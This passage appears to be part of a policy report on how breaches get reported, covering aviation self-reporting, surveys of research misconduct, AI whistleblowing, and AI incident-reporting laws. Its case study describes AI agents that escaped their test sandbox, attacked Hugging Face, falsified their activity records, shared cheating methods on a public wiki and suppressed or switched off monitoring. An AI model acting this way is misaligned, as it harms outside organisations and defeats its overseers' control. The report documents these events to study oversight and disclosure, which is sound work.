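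The last promise is valuable because pilots often expect someone to notice their mistakes. A controller can see on radar that an aircraft has flown at the wrong altitude, so a pilot who reports the error loses nothing and is protected if someone noticed it. An AI company's mistake may leave evidence only in the company's own records, so an employee who stays silent may run little risk.

Pilots also have reason to fear the FAA, since it can take away their licence, but the FAA can remove that fear by promising not to punish mistakes. An AI employee is more likely to fear losing a job or equity, and a regulator's promise would not protect either. An AI programme would need to bind employers as well, or hide the reporter's identity from them.

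Anonymity is harder to protect in AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots could have written a report about a confusing runway sign, but a report about a test of a particular model may point to one company and a team of five. Removing enough detail to protect the team could also remove what other developers need to learn from the report. Competitors might also study AI reports for clues about unreleased models, whereas a report of a near miss on a runway reveals few commercial secrets.

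AI also has no established counterpart to NASA, which has the technical skill to understand reports, no power to punish and a long record of keeping secret the names of people who report. Even in aviation, the programme's benefits are hard to measure. Toffel and Short quote a 2004 finding by congressional auditors that the FAA and NASA had no formal national system for evaluating it.

The FAA's protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, so a similar AI programme would not help an executive who knowingly skipped a safety test. It would suit failures like the missing classifiers on Anthropic's contractor platforms, which nobody appears to have intended. An employee who noticed the empty logs could have reported them without accusing anyone.

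## Surveys of scientists and AI workers

Surveys can uncover breaches that nobody reported, unlike court records and hotline figures, which start from a report. Survey results depend on respondents' memory and candour, and on who chooses to reply. Researchers have surveyed scientists about ethical breaches since the 1980s, but few have surveyed the staff of AI companies.

### What scientists admit and what they see

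*How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?* (Fanelli, 2009) combined surveys conducted between about 1986 and 2005, mostly in the United States. In seven surveys that asked scientists about their own conduct, about 2% admitted to having fabricated, falsified or altered data or results at least once (95% CI 0.9% to 4.5%). In twelve surveys that asked about colleagues, 14% knew of a colleague who had done so (95% CI 10% to 20%). When surveys up to 2020 are included and plagiarism is also counted, the figures are 2.9% for scientists' own conduct and 15.5% for colleagues' conduct.

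This gap could arise even if every scientist answered honestly. If 20 out of 1,000 scientists have falsified data and seven different colleagues know about each of them, 140 people (14%) can report a colleague's falsification but only 20 (2%) can report their own. Some suspicions about colleagues are also mistaken, and scientists may judge others more harshly, regarding a change to their own data as an improvement and the same change by a colleague as falsification.

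Some survey results nevertheless suggest that scientists under-report their own misconduct. Among postdoctoral researchers at one Californian university, 3.4% said they had modified data, but 17% were willing to select or omit data to improve their results. At another, 4.9% of trainees said they had modified results, but 81% were willing to select, omit or invent data to win a grant or publish a paper. Over the years, the share of scientists who admitted misconduct fell, but the share who had seen it in colleagues did not fall significantly. Fanelli suggests that scientists had become less willing to admit misconduct, rather than that they were committing less of it.

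The wording of the question also affects how much people admit. Scientists admitted less misconduct when a survey used the words "fabrication" or "falsification" than when it asked about "altering" or "modifying" data. An AI company that asked employees whether they had violated its safety policy would probably hear of fewer breaches than one that asked whether they had ever skipped a required step in a test.

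Surveys can make people more candid by using a "randomised response" method, so that nobody can tell whether a particular person's yes is an admission of misconduct. In a simple version, each person secretly tosses a coin, says yes if it lands heads and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If 540 of 1,000 people say yes, about 500 did so because of the coin. The other 40 come from the roughly 500 who answered truthfully, so about 8% of people are guilty.

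*Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues, 2022) used a version of this method in a national survey of Dutch academics. It estimated that 8.3% had fabricated or falsified research at least once in the previous three years (95% confidence interval: 6.2% to 10.3%). That is about four times Fanelli's figure for admitted misconduct, although most of the older surveys did not limit the question to three years. The method may have made people more honest, but an earlier test of it on American economists did not produce more admissions. The response rate was only 21% at the institutions where it could be calculated, so the 6,813 people who completed the survey may have been more honest than their colleagues or more interested in misconduct.

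The Dutch survey also offers some support for the economic models, in which people behave better when they expect to be caught. Researchers who thought that reviewers were likely to detect questionable practices had lower odds of having fabricated or falsified anything. Expecting collaborators to detect them made no clear difference, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect. If there is no effect, it may be because collaborators notice problems but keep quiet.

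### What happens to the cases people see

The best-known survey of unreported misconduct is the polling company Gallup's 2005 survey for the US Office of Research Integrity (ORI), which oversees investigations of misconduct in federally funded health research. Titus, Wells and Rhoades published the main results in *Nature* in 2008, and Wells (2006) gives the full account in *Observing and Reporting Suspected Misconduct in Biomedical Research*. Gallup sent anonymous questionnaires to 4,298 scientists who led projects for the National Institutes of Health (NIH). It chose only one scientist from each department so that two people would not describe the same incident.

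About half of the scientists surveyed replied, and 192 of them described 265 incidents from the previous three years. Reviewers removed 64 that did not fit the federal definition of misconduct, which covers only fabrication, falsification and plagiarism. Of the remaining 201, the respondents had reported 49 (24%) to their institution and someone else had reported 67 (33%). Nobody had reported 75 (37%), as far as the respondents knew, and the rest were unclear.

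Scientists who knew the rules described fewer unreported incidents. The table counts one incident per scientist.

| | Nobody reported it | Someone else reported it | The respondent reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had read the institution's policy (114 scientists) | 29% | 42% | 29% |
| Had not read it (36) | 58% | 19% | 22% |
| Knew whom to tell (127) | 30% | 42% | 28% |
| Did not know whom to tell (22) | 68% | 9% | 23% |

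Wells takes this as support for training and clear procedures. But most of the difference comes from reports by other people, which the respondent's own knowledge of the policy is very unlikely to have caused. A formal investigation may instead have led everyone in the department to read the policy. The incidents that nobody else reported are better evidence for training. Among scientists who knew of such an incident, 33 of the 66 who had read the policy reported it themselves, compared with 8 of the 29 who had not. Even this difference could arise because conscientious people are more likely both to read policies and to report misconduct.

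Finding the right person to report a breach to can be hard. *Survey study of research integrity officers' perceptions of research practices* describes Google searches in June 2020 for the "Research Integrity Officer" at 62 leading North American universities. Nine of the searches found nothing.

A report to the institution may also go no further. Wells extrapolated from the survey to the roughly 155,000 people who work on NIH grants, cautiously assuming that scientists who did not reply had seen nothing. He estimated that these people would observe about 2,300 suspected cases a year and that about 1,350 would be reported to institutions. But institutions reported only 114 allegations a year to ORI, which made about 12 findings of misconduct. If the estimate is roughly right, more suspected cases stopped at institutions than went unreported. Institutions may have dismissed many of these for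 good reason, since ORI had substantiated only about 6% of the allegations it received from 1994 to 2003.

Nearly all of Gallup's respondents were senior scientists in charge of projects, much like managers in a company, but only 10% had seen the suspected misconduct happen. The largest group, 31%, had first heard about it from someone else and then seen the evidence themselves. Respondents most often suspected postdoctoral researchers, followed by professors and other senior scientists. Students and technicians might have described different cases, including misconduct that their supervisors were hiding.

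Witnesses can also act without filing a formal report. In one survey in Fanelli's review, American health education professors had confronted the person responsible in 56% of 33 cases, told a supervisor in 36% and told an ethics review board in 12%. A private confrontation may stop the breach, but it leaves no record for anyone who later checks whether the person has done it before. None of the surveys in the review asked whether the witness's action had worked.

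### What AI workers have told researchers

Earlier studies of technology workers were mostly about their concerns, which need not involve a breach. For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen, Dabbish and Herbsleb surveyed and interviewed software engineers, whose concerns ranged from individual bugs to the existence of their industry. Even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve their concerns, because their positions were insecure or their employers had reasons to carry on. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) covered a government-commissioned report on staff at leading AI companies. The report's co-author called the staff's level of concern "difficult to overstate".

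*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers about their attitudes to the technology. No published survey of comparable size appears to have asked AI workers what breaches they have seen and whether they reported them.

The closest evidence comes from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin nonprofit that supports whistleblowers and campaigns for companies to publish their reporting policies. Its campaign page *AI Companies* draws on interviews with current and former employees and contractors of frontier companies. A large share of the interviewees did not know about or did not understand their company's internal system for raising concerns. Some suspected that reporting would be useless, or even a trap. According to one former insider, managers automatically found out if an employee attended training on internal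 reporting.

*The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, gives some figures from AIWI's survey of insiders. Most respondents did not know whether their company had a whistleblowing policy, and more than 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers. About half doubted they could judge whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern. None were confident that regulators would understand their concerns, let alone act on them, and all wanted companies to publish their policies. The host, Nathan Labenz, who presents most of these figures in his introduction, donates to AIWI.

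Neither the campaign page nor Labenz's introduction says how many insiders took part or how AIWI recruited them, which makes the unanimous answers hard to interpret. If ten randomly chosen employees all agree, as many as a quarter of their colleagues could plausibly disagree, compared with about 3% if a hundred agree. People who talk to a whistleblowing organisation are also not a random sample. They are probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues, so the average employee probably knows even less about company policies. But employees who know and trust the internal channel have less reason to talk to AIWI, so its sample could also make companies look worse than they are.

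AIWI's findings support its campaign, which is a reason for caution but not for dismissing them. Whether people have heard of a policy is a question of fact, and less open to interpretation than whether they trust it. The answers may also be out of date, because some companies have since published their policies.

AIWI has since invited staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to take a new survey. It developed the survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. The questions cover awareness of concerns, barriers to speaking up, how people evaluate concerns and where they would take them. In June 2026 the survey page still described the report as forthcoming, and AIWI does not appear to have published any results since.

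The survey's design shows how hard it is to protect respondents while also checking who they are. Every question is optional, including the name of the employer. To exclude outsiders, AIWI controls how people reach the survey, asks trivial questions that only insiders should be able to answer, and looks for contradictory or suspicious responses. It promises not to collect metadata but says elsewhere on the same page that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, which may well deter nervous employees from taking part.

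Employers can also affect who answers surveys. AIWI once ran a campaign asking employees of a technology company whether they supported internal whistleblowing channels. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one AI company responded to AIWI's campaigning with a cease-and-desist letter. Staff who heard about such a letter might hesitate to answer an anonymous survey from AIWI.

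Randomised response could reassure respondents, but it needs a large sample. With the coin toss described above and a true rate of 8%, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points for 200 respondents and still more than 4 points for 2,000. The larger sample may be precise enough for an industry-wide estimate, but the method would reveal little about a safety team of 50.

### Why people say they stay silent

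Gallup asked all respondents what would make reporting more likely, and coded the replies into 2,733 suggestions. Protection or anonymity came up 536 times, far more than anything else. Training came up 297 times, and having a system or a person to report to came up 187 times. Only 45 suggestions concerned enforcing the policy, and 36 concerned rewards or support for people who report. Gallup did not ask scientists why they had kept quiet about particular incidents.

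Scientists therefore seem to think fear matters most, though most of those who answered had not seen misconduct themselves. In the experiments, however, rewards usually increased reporting, while most of the Amsterdam students stayed silent even though they could report anonymously. People may not realise how much money would influence them, or may not like to say so.

Some insiders at AI companies also fear retaliation, but not necessarily dismissal. One told AIWI to expect "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". Scientists face a similar danger, because their peers review papers and grant applications anonymously. It is hard to prove that a bad review or a dull assignment was retaliation. In *NSF Fellows' perceptions about incentives, research misconduct, and scientific integrity*, fewer than one in three recipients of a US research fellowship said they would report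 misconduct, and more than half were not sure what they would do. The paper mentions the danger of retaliation by anonymous reviewers when discussing why so few said they would report.

A sense of futility is harder to separate from fear. In *Assessing research misconduct in Iran*, 73% of medical academics thought that a typical research coordinator who knew of misconduct by a project's leader or co-investigator would do nothing, and 70% thought so when the wrongdoer was another member of the team. If fear of powerful people were the main reason for silence, the difference should be larger. Academics who considered their institution's policies effective were more likely to expect the coordinator to report misconduct. Those who were aware of misconduct were less likely to, which suggests that seeing how such cases turn out can make people more pessimistic. However, these academics were guessing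 about someone else's behaviour.

Some AI insiders told AIWI that reporting internally would be ineffective, and none of the insiders in the survey Labenz describes trusted regulators to understand their concerns. If such views are widespread, better whistleblower protection alone may not produce many more reports.

There is less evidence about loyalty. CAUT's *Survey exposes surprisingly high rates of research fraud among US scientists*, an article by an association of Canadian university teachers, lists reluctance to cast suspicion among the reasons Titus, Wells and Rhoades suggested for the unreported cases. This was their interpretation, and the survey did not measure it. It would fit the health education professors' preference for private confrontation and the finding that Afghan civil servants reported fewer absences when offered money. Loyalty does not appear in AIWI's published findings,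 but this doesn't show that AI workers feel none, because the most loyal employees are probably the least likely to talk to a whistleblowing organisation.

Doubt about whether something is a breach affects both groups, but in different ways. Gallup printed the federal definition in its questionnaire, yet scientists still described 64 incidents that did not meet it. Nine of these concerned ethics review or the treatment of research subjects, so they may well have broken other rules. Other researchers don't see some breaches as wrong. *Scientific dishonesty* surveyed 189 Norwegian doctoral students. Most said they would report misconduct, but 10% thought it acceptable to falsify or fabricate data to speed up publication if they were confident of their findings. Researchers who don't consider such conduct wrong will not report it, even if they aren't afraid to.

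AI workers seem less sure of their own judgement. Insiders repeatedly asked AIWI how they could get an expert opinion on something worrying without revealing confidential information. AIWI's *Third Opinion* service passes workers' questions to independent experts anonymously. It may help with general technical questions, such as whether a certain kind of test is adequate, but it is less useful when the answer depends on details of an unreleased model that the employee can't share.

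## Incident-reporting laws and the 2026 Hugging Face breach

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that makes some self-reporting mandatory. Developers of the most powerful AI models must report any **critical safety incident**. Arnold and Llerena point out that all three laws define this term identically. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its first serious test came that July, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face's systems. State officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the breach.

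### What developers must report

An event is a critical safety incident if it fits one of four categories:

1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
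4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single event involving a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Only certain kinds of event count, including a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

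Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report only has to give the date, a plain description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows only 72 hours for reporting and sets a maximum penalty of $3 million for repeated violations.

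KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* stresses that these reports go to the state, not the public. SB 53 exempts them from public-records requests, and the emergency office will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. Based on the economic models, this secrecy may encourage more reporting than the fine does, because it spares developers much of the bad publicity.

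None of the four categories is a breach in itself. If a developer skips a promised safety test and nobody gets hurt, it has no incident to report. The attorney general can fine a large developer for not following its own published safety framework, but SB 53 does not require the developer to disclose the failure. The state therefore still depends on insiders and outsiders to learn of most breaches, and SB 53 protects some employees who report.

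The European Union's AI Act creates two reporting duties. Providers of high-risk systems, such as AI for screening job applicants, must report serious incidents, usually within 15 days, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the rules for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents "without undue delay" since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce this on 2 August 2026. The Act counts serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights as serious incidents. A code of practice that OpenAI signed adds reporting deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

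The European duty is broader than California's, but it may not have covered the Hugging Face attack either. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that the rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the attack, which OpenAI used only internally. The Act mainly governs models that companies put on the market. It might still cover GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that played a smaller part, if the attack caused enough harm to count as serious.

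### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, and had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them. Agents running on these models were supposed to stay isolated from one another and from the internet. But about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents were looking for ways to cheat on the test, and no human told them to attack another company.

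Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the alert on 27 June. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) lists the contacts between the two companies.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves the first known message for other agents |
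| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity, but the testing continues |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security investigation after an outage, makes repairs and then resumes its hacking tests |
| About 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI gets in touch |
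| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring detects agents intruding on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, learns that it already has, and realises that the two incidents are connected |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly takes responsibility |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |

Hugging Face correctly suspected autonomous agents and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help, but it could not identify the attacker. OpenAI had the records that could identify the agents, but did not know they had attacked Hugging Face until the two companies exchanged information. If Hugging Face had stayed silent, OpenAI would probably still have contacted it on 20 July about the credentials, but it is less clear whether the public would have heard about the breach.

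California wrote in its later lawsuit that OpenAI itself claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack, but OpenAI credits its own alert on 19 July in its August account. Both versions could be partly right, since OpenAI found the agents in its own network through the alert and learned what else they had done by talking with Hugging Face.

The earlier warnings are more troubling. OpenAI says one of its teams saw some of the activity on the agents' message board in late May, six weeks before the attack, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or understand the significance of the messages. Either the team did not recognise how serious the problem was, or its report did not reach anyone who could act on it. OpenAI is still reviewing how this happened.

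### Applying the four categories

The first category does not apply because nobody reported a death or injury, although the agents obtained credentials and some private data. The third does not apply for the same reason, even though OpenAI had lost control of its agents.

The second category is a closer match, because the definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks carried out without human oversight. But this attack was too small to qualify, since it injured no one and its financial cost was far below $1 billion.

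That leaves the fourth category, which has several conditions. The first is that the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought this uncertain because little was known about whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Some evidence came from the August investigation, in which METR found that agents had researched ways to alter the records of their own activity, and that about 7% of the records it evaluated contained small falsifications.

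The legal question is harder because the agents were apparently trying to fool an automated scorer, which they wrongly expected to check their records for cheating. A prosecutor could argue that the scorer and the records were both part of OpenAI's controls. OpenAI could reply that cheating on a test is different from evading supervision.

The second condition is that the deception happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. The event arguably meets this condition, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, and Arnold and Llerena found nothing to suggest that OpenAI was trying to provoke deception or an attack on a real company. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deception.

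The last condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena argue that most improvements in AI capabilities increase the potential for harm, and that an attack that did limited damage falls far short of mass injury. But OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that capable agents can now take dangerous actions that no human directed. That would make it awkward for OpenAI to argue that the incident revealed no material increase in risk.

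The fourth category was a closer call than the state's public position suggests. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the emergency office said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. METR published its evidence of falsified records 16 days later. The office later defended the law's narrow scope, saying the state did not intend SB 53 to cover every security problem at an AI company.

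This aim is reasonable, because AI companies have ordinary security problems like any other business, and an office that receives hundreds of trivial reports may overlook an important one. But critics of the law were not asking for reports of every such problem. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer has to report only after settling difficult questions about deception and risk, even though a report is meant to help others answer them. They would require reports of surprising events, advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, and safety or security failures, even when nobody has been harmed. A developer could first send a simple notice and provide the details after dealing with the emergency.

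Other critics blamed Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of an earlier bill, SB 1047. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. It would have applied to a model acting autonomously in ways its user did not request, without requiring an injury. However, the incident would also have had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm, so lawyers might have had much the same argument. The bill's requirement for annual outside audits could have made more difference, because auditors might have noticed the warnings from May and June. Newsom's office answered that the state had designed SB 53 to be updated as threats evolve.

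The public also cannot tell whether developers are following the current law. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said there that this was "unclear to date". The developer first decides whether an event must be reported, and a regulator that receives no report may have no reason to check.

### Late discovery and late disclosure

A company can report an incident late because it did not know about it or because it knew and waited. A reporting deadline only addresses the waiting, because it is counted from when the company discovers the incident. Discovering incidents sooner requires better monitoring. The Hugging Face attack and the incidents that came to light around it differ in this respect.

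| Incident | Late discovery? | Late disclosure? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' messages and internet access during OpenAI's training, from May | Partly: a team saw signs in late May, but key leaders did not know | Yes: the public learned of it in August |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July | Yes, by about a week | No: OpenAI disclosed it the day after making the connection |
| OpenAI agents on a German wiki, from May | Probably, by two months or more | Yes, by weeks, according to press reports |
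| Anthropic's three intrusions | Yes: a later review found them | No clear evidence |
| Meta's incidents | Unknown | Unknown |

A 15-day deadline would have changed nothing in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI went public within two days of its alert. The deadline might have mattered if the 15 days had started in late May, because a report would then have been due by mid-June, about a month before the attack. But SB 53 did not cover what the team had seen, and a company may not count as having discovered something that only a few of its employees know. A wider law would have to specify whose knowledge counts, or companies would benefit from keeping their leaders uninformed.

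The evidence of late disclosure is strongest for the German wiki. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) reported that agents had made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a site for programmers that anyone can edit. The agents used it to share ways of cheating on tasks and hiding their behaviour. The site's moderator began deleting their pages in June, and the agents made backups.

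Researchers including Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, found the edits in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised activity by AI agents. The evidence that the agents belonged to OpenAI was circumstantial but fairly strong. About half had chosen names that suggested a link to the company. Much of the traffic came from a Microsoft cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees repeatedly visited the site afterwards.

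Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the German activity for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI first said it could not respond to a report it had not seen. It also said the German activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and so would not have belonged in a report on that incident. This explains why that report omitted the activity, but not why OpenAI published nothing else about it. Three days later, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had acknowledged its agents' use of the wiki.

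Four anonymous sources also told Reuters that attempts to widen OpenAI's internal investigation had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI said it was false that its legal team had discouraged investigation. If the sources are right, the resistance would be an example of the incentive not to investigate that Arlen and Kraakman described. Anonymous accounts cannot settle whether it happened, and people who wanted a wider investigation may have been more willing to talk to a reporter.

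The facts of Anthropic's three intrusions mainly suggest that they were discovered late. The company disclosed them within days of OpenAI's announcement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Meta disclosed similar incidents at about the same time. In both companies' cases, agents had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' working systems. Public accounts do not establish when Meta first knew of its incidents.

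Meta's disclosure illustrates why a developer's silence is weak evidence that it has had no failures. In July, KQED listed Meta among the developers that had not disclosed any such failure, and warned that this did not mean they had had none. Within days, Meta disclosed one. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* adds that METR had already documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies. On 20 July, the day before it took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused an unreleased model after the model escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

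The sequence only loosely resembles the unraveling argument, in which companies disclose because the public suspects those that stay silent. Anthropic did not know its own record until OpenAI's incident gave it a reason to check. One company's disclosure can help others find their own incidents by showing them what to look for, but the disclosing company does not receive that benefit.

### What the outside investigators could not examine

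OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days at the company over three visits. They received about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and the messages the agents had sent one another. OpenAI had planned only one two-day visit. After the researchers raised questions about how it had put together the data, it invited them back and gave them a more complete set.

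The agreed period covered the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything the researchers read dated from 7 July or later. The period left out the first signs in May, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own network, and 19 to 21 July, when OpenAI discovered and disclosed its role. The alert on 27 June fell within the period, but OpenAI's response to it was out of scope.

Mission Local reports that the investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or whether it took appropriate action on what it knew. METR also lists OpenAI's investigation process and planned repairs as out of scope. The investigators did not see OpenAI's own report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their task. They could establish in detail what the agents had done but not who at OpenAI had known about it or when, so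 the public has to rely on OpenAI and anonymous sources for that.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, except a general description of the scope and terms. It limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although their private report to the company had included more than 100. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where METR noted a removal in its report. This assurance is useful, but it doesn't cover the questions that the investigators had agreed not to ask.

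METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments, worth roughly $400,000. In a footnote, METR writes that it relies on good working relationships with companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. These concerns affected some of its drafting, editing and redaction decisions, although it stands by its conclusions. This is the conflict of interest that the economic models predict for an unpaid evaluator that needs continued access. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but readers should still take it into account.

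The records were so long that the researchers left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Some activity was missing from the data, and the agents under investigation had falsified a few records. These problems cast little doubt on the main finding that hundreds of agents took part in the attack, but the specific numbers are estimates.

A regulator with legal powers could have chosen which dates to investigate and traced the evidence back to May. SB 53 lets California collect a developer's reports, but Arnold and Llerena argue that authorities also need powers to investigate. They list basic questions that a short incident report would not answer, including how the company detected the problem, how soon it told those affected, and whether it had seen anything similar before. The outside investigation did not address the company's conduct on any of these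 points.

### Proposals to widen the law

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for AI companies to be legally required to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had declined to support until after Governor Newsom signed it. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It proposed defining these incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information.

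This wording would cover the attack on Hugging Face and, because it includes the word "could", a failed attempt as well. It would probably not cover the German wiki, where anyone could edit the pages and there was little confidential information to compromise. It also would not cover the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own network, since OpenAI is not a third party. OpenAI did separately ask for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. A definition based on losing control of a model, without requiring injury, would cover all three incidents.

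Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, welcomed OpenAI's recognition that a model can be dangerous before its release, but remarked on the company's earlier conduct towards the bill. According to The Next Web, a Business Insider journalist read the request more cynically, as a chance for OpenAI to advertise how powerful its unreleased models were and take credit for caution. The request also made commercial sense, because OpenAI had already suffered the publicity and a law that applied to everyone would force its competitors to disclose their failures too. That doesn't make the proposal bad, since a shared duty to report is the usual solution when each company fears being the only one to disclose.

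The request came in the last days of California's legislative session, and no amendment appears to have passed. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, still listed getting the government enough information about serious incidents among the things California needed to do. The report describes SB 53 as an exchange in which the state trusts developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check what the developers say. The law is meant to produce evidence for later policy.

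The Hugging Face attack exposed a weakness in that exchange. Judging by the emergency office's statement, the best-documented AI incident of the year did not qualify even for a short report, so the state's incident records may contain nothing about it. Ziosi and colleagues call the law a critical first step and think California's early choices in implementing it, including how it sorts incident information, will shape its approach for years. Two of the writers have since moved, one to the emergency office and one to Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI. All three organisations have a stake in these choices.

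Even detailed reports would achieve little if they stayed with an office that could not use them. Arnold and Llerena write that states often lack the expertise to deal with national security threats, yet some state laws restrict what agencies can share about companies' internal use of AI. They name Illinois as a state where agencies might be unable to share such information. The EU's law, by contrast, allows confidential sharing with non-EU countries under an agreement.

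### The subpoena and the lawsuit

Other officials acted without waiting for new reporting rules. On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General's Office announced that 15 states were demanding answers from OpenAI (*Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Alabama issued a subpoena later that month (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

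Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. He asked a court to order changes to the company's practices and to make it give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The stated legal grounds are California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are far older than SB 53 and do not depend on its definition of a critical safety incident. Bonta called OpenAI's conduct a danger to the public even though the attack was too small to be reportable under SB 53.

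The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* treats the attack as the result of a breach by OpenAI. It alleges that OpenAI had promised secure test environments and robust monitoring, broke its internal policies, and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. It rejects the description of the AI as "rogue" and calls the attack entirely foreseeable. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. The warnings in May and June support the claim that OpenAI had reason to worry, but they do not show that anyone with the authority to stop the tests had understood them.

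According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The public had heard of only a few of these cases. Many may have been minor, since losing control could mean anything from a blocked attempt to reach the internet to the attack on Hugging Face. But a state office could easily handle 80 short reports, which weakens the argument that a wider law would create too much paperwork for officials.

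The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. It says the company answered subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to detail all the incidents it knew about. If that is accurate, the subpoenas produced little more than OpenAI had already chosen to publish. A court can compel much fuller disclosure, but that may take years.

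OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, published technical and independent reports, and strengthened its safeguards. He added that the company would continue to work constructively with the attorney general's office.

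The complaint cites OpenAI's own public disclosure in early October that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. That discovery may fit the fourth category of SB 53 better than the Hugging Face attack, because it directly concerns a developer's monitoring. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI reported it to the emergency office.

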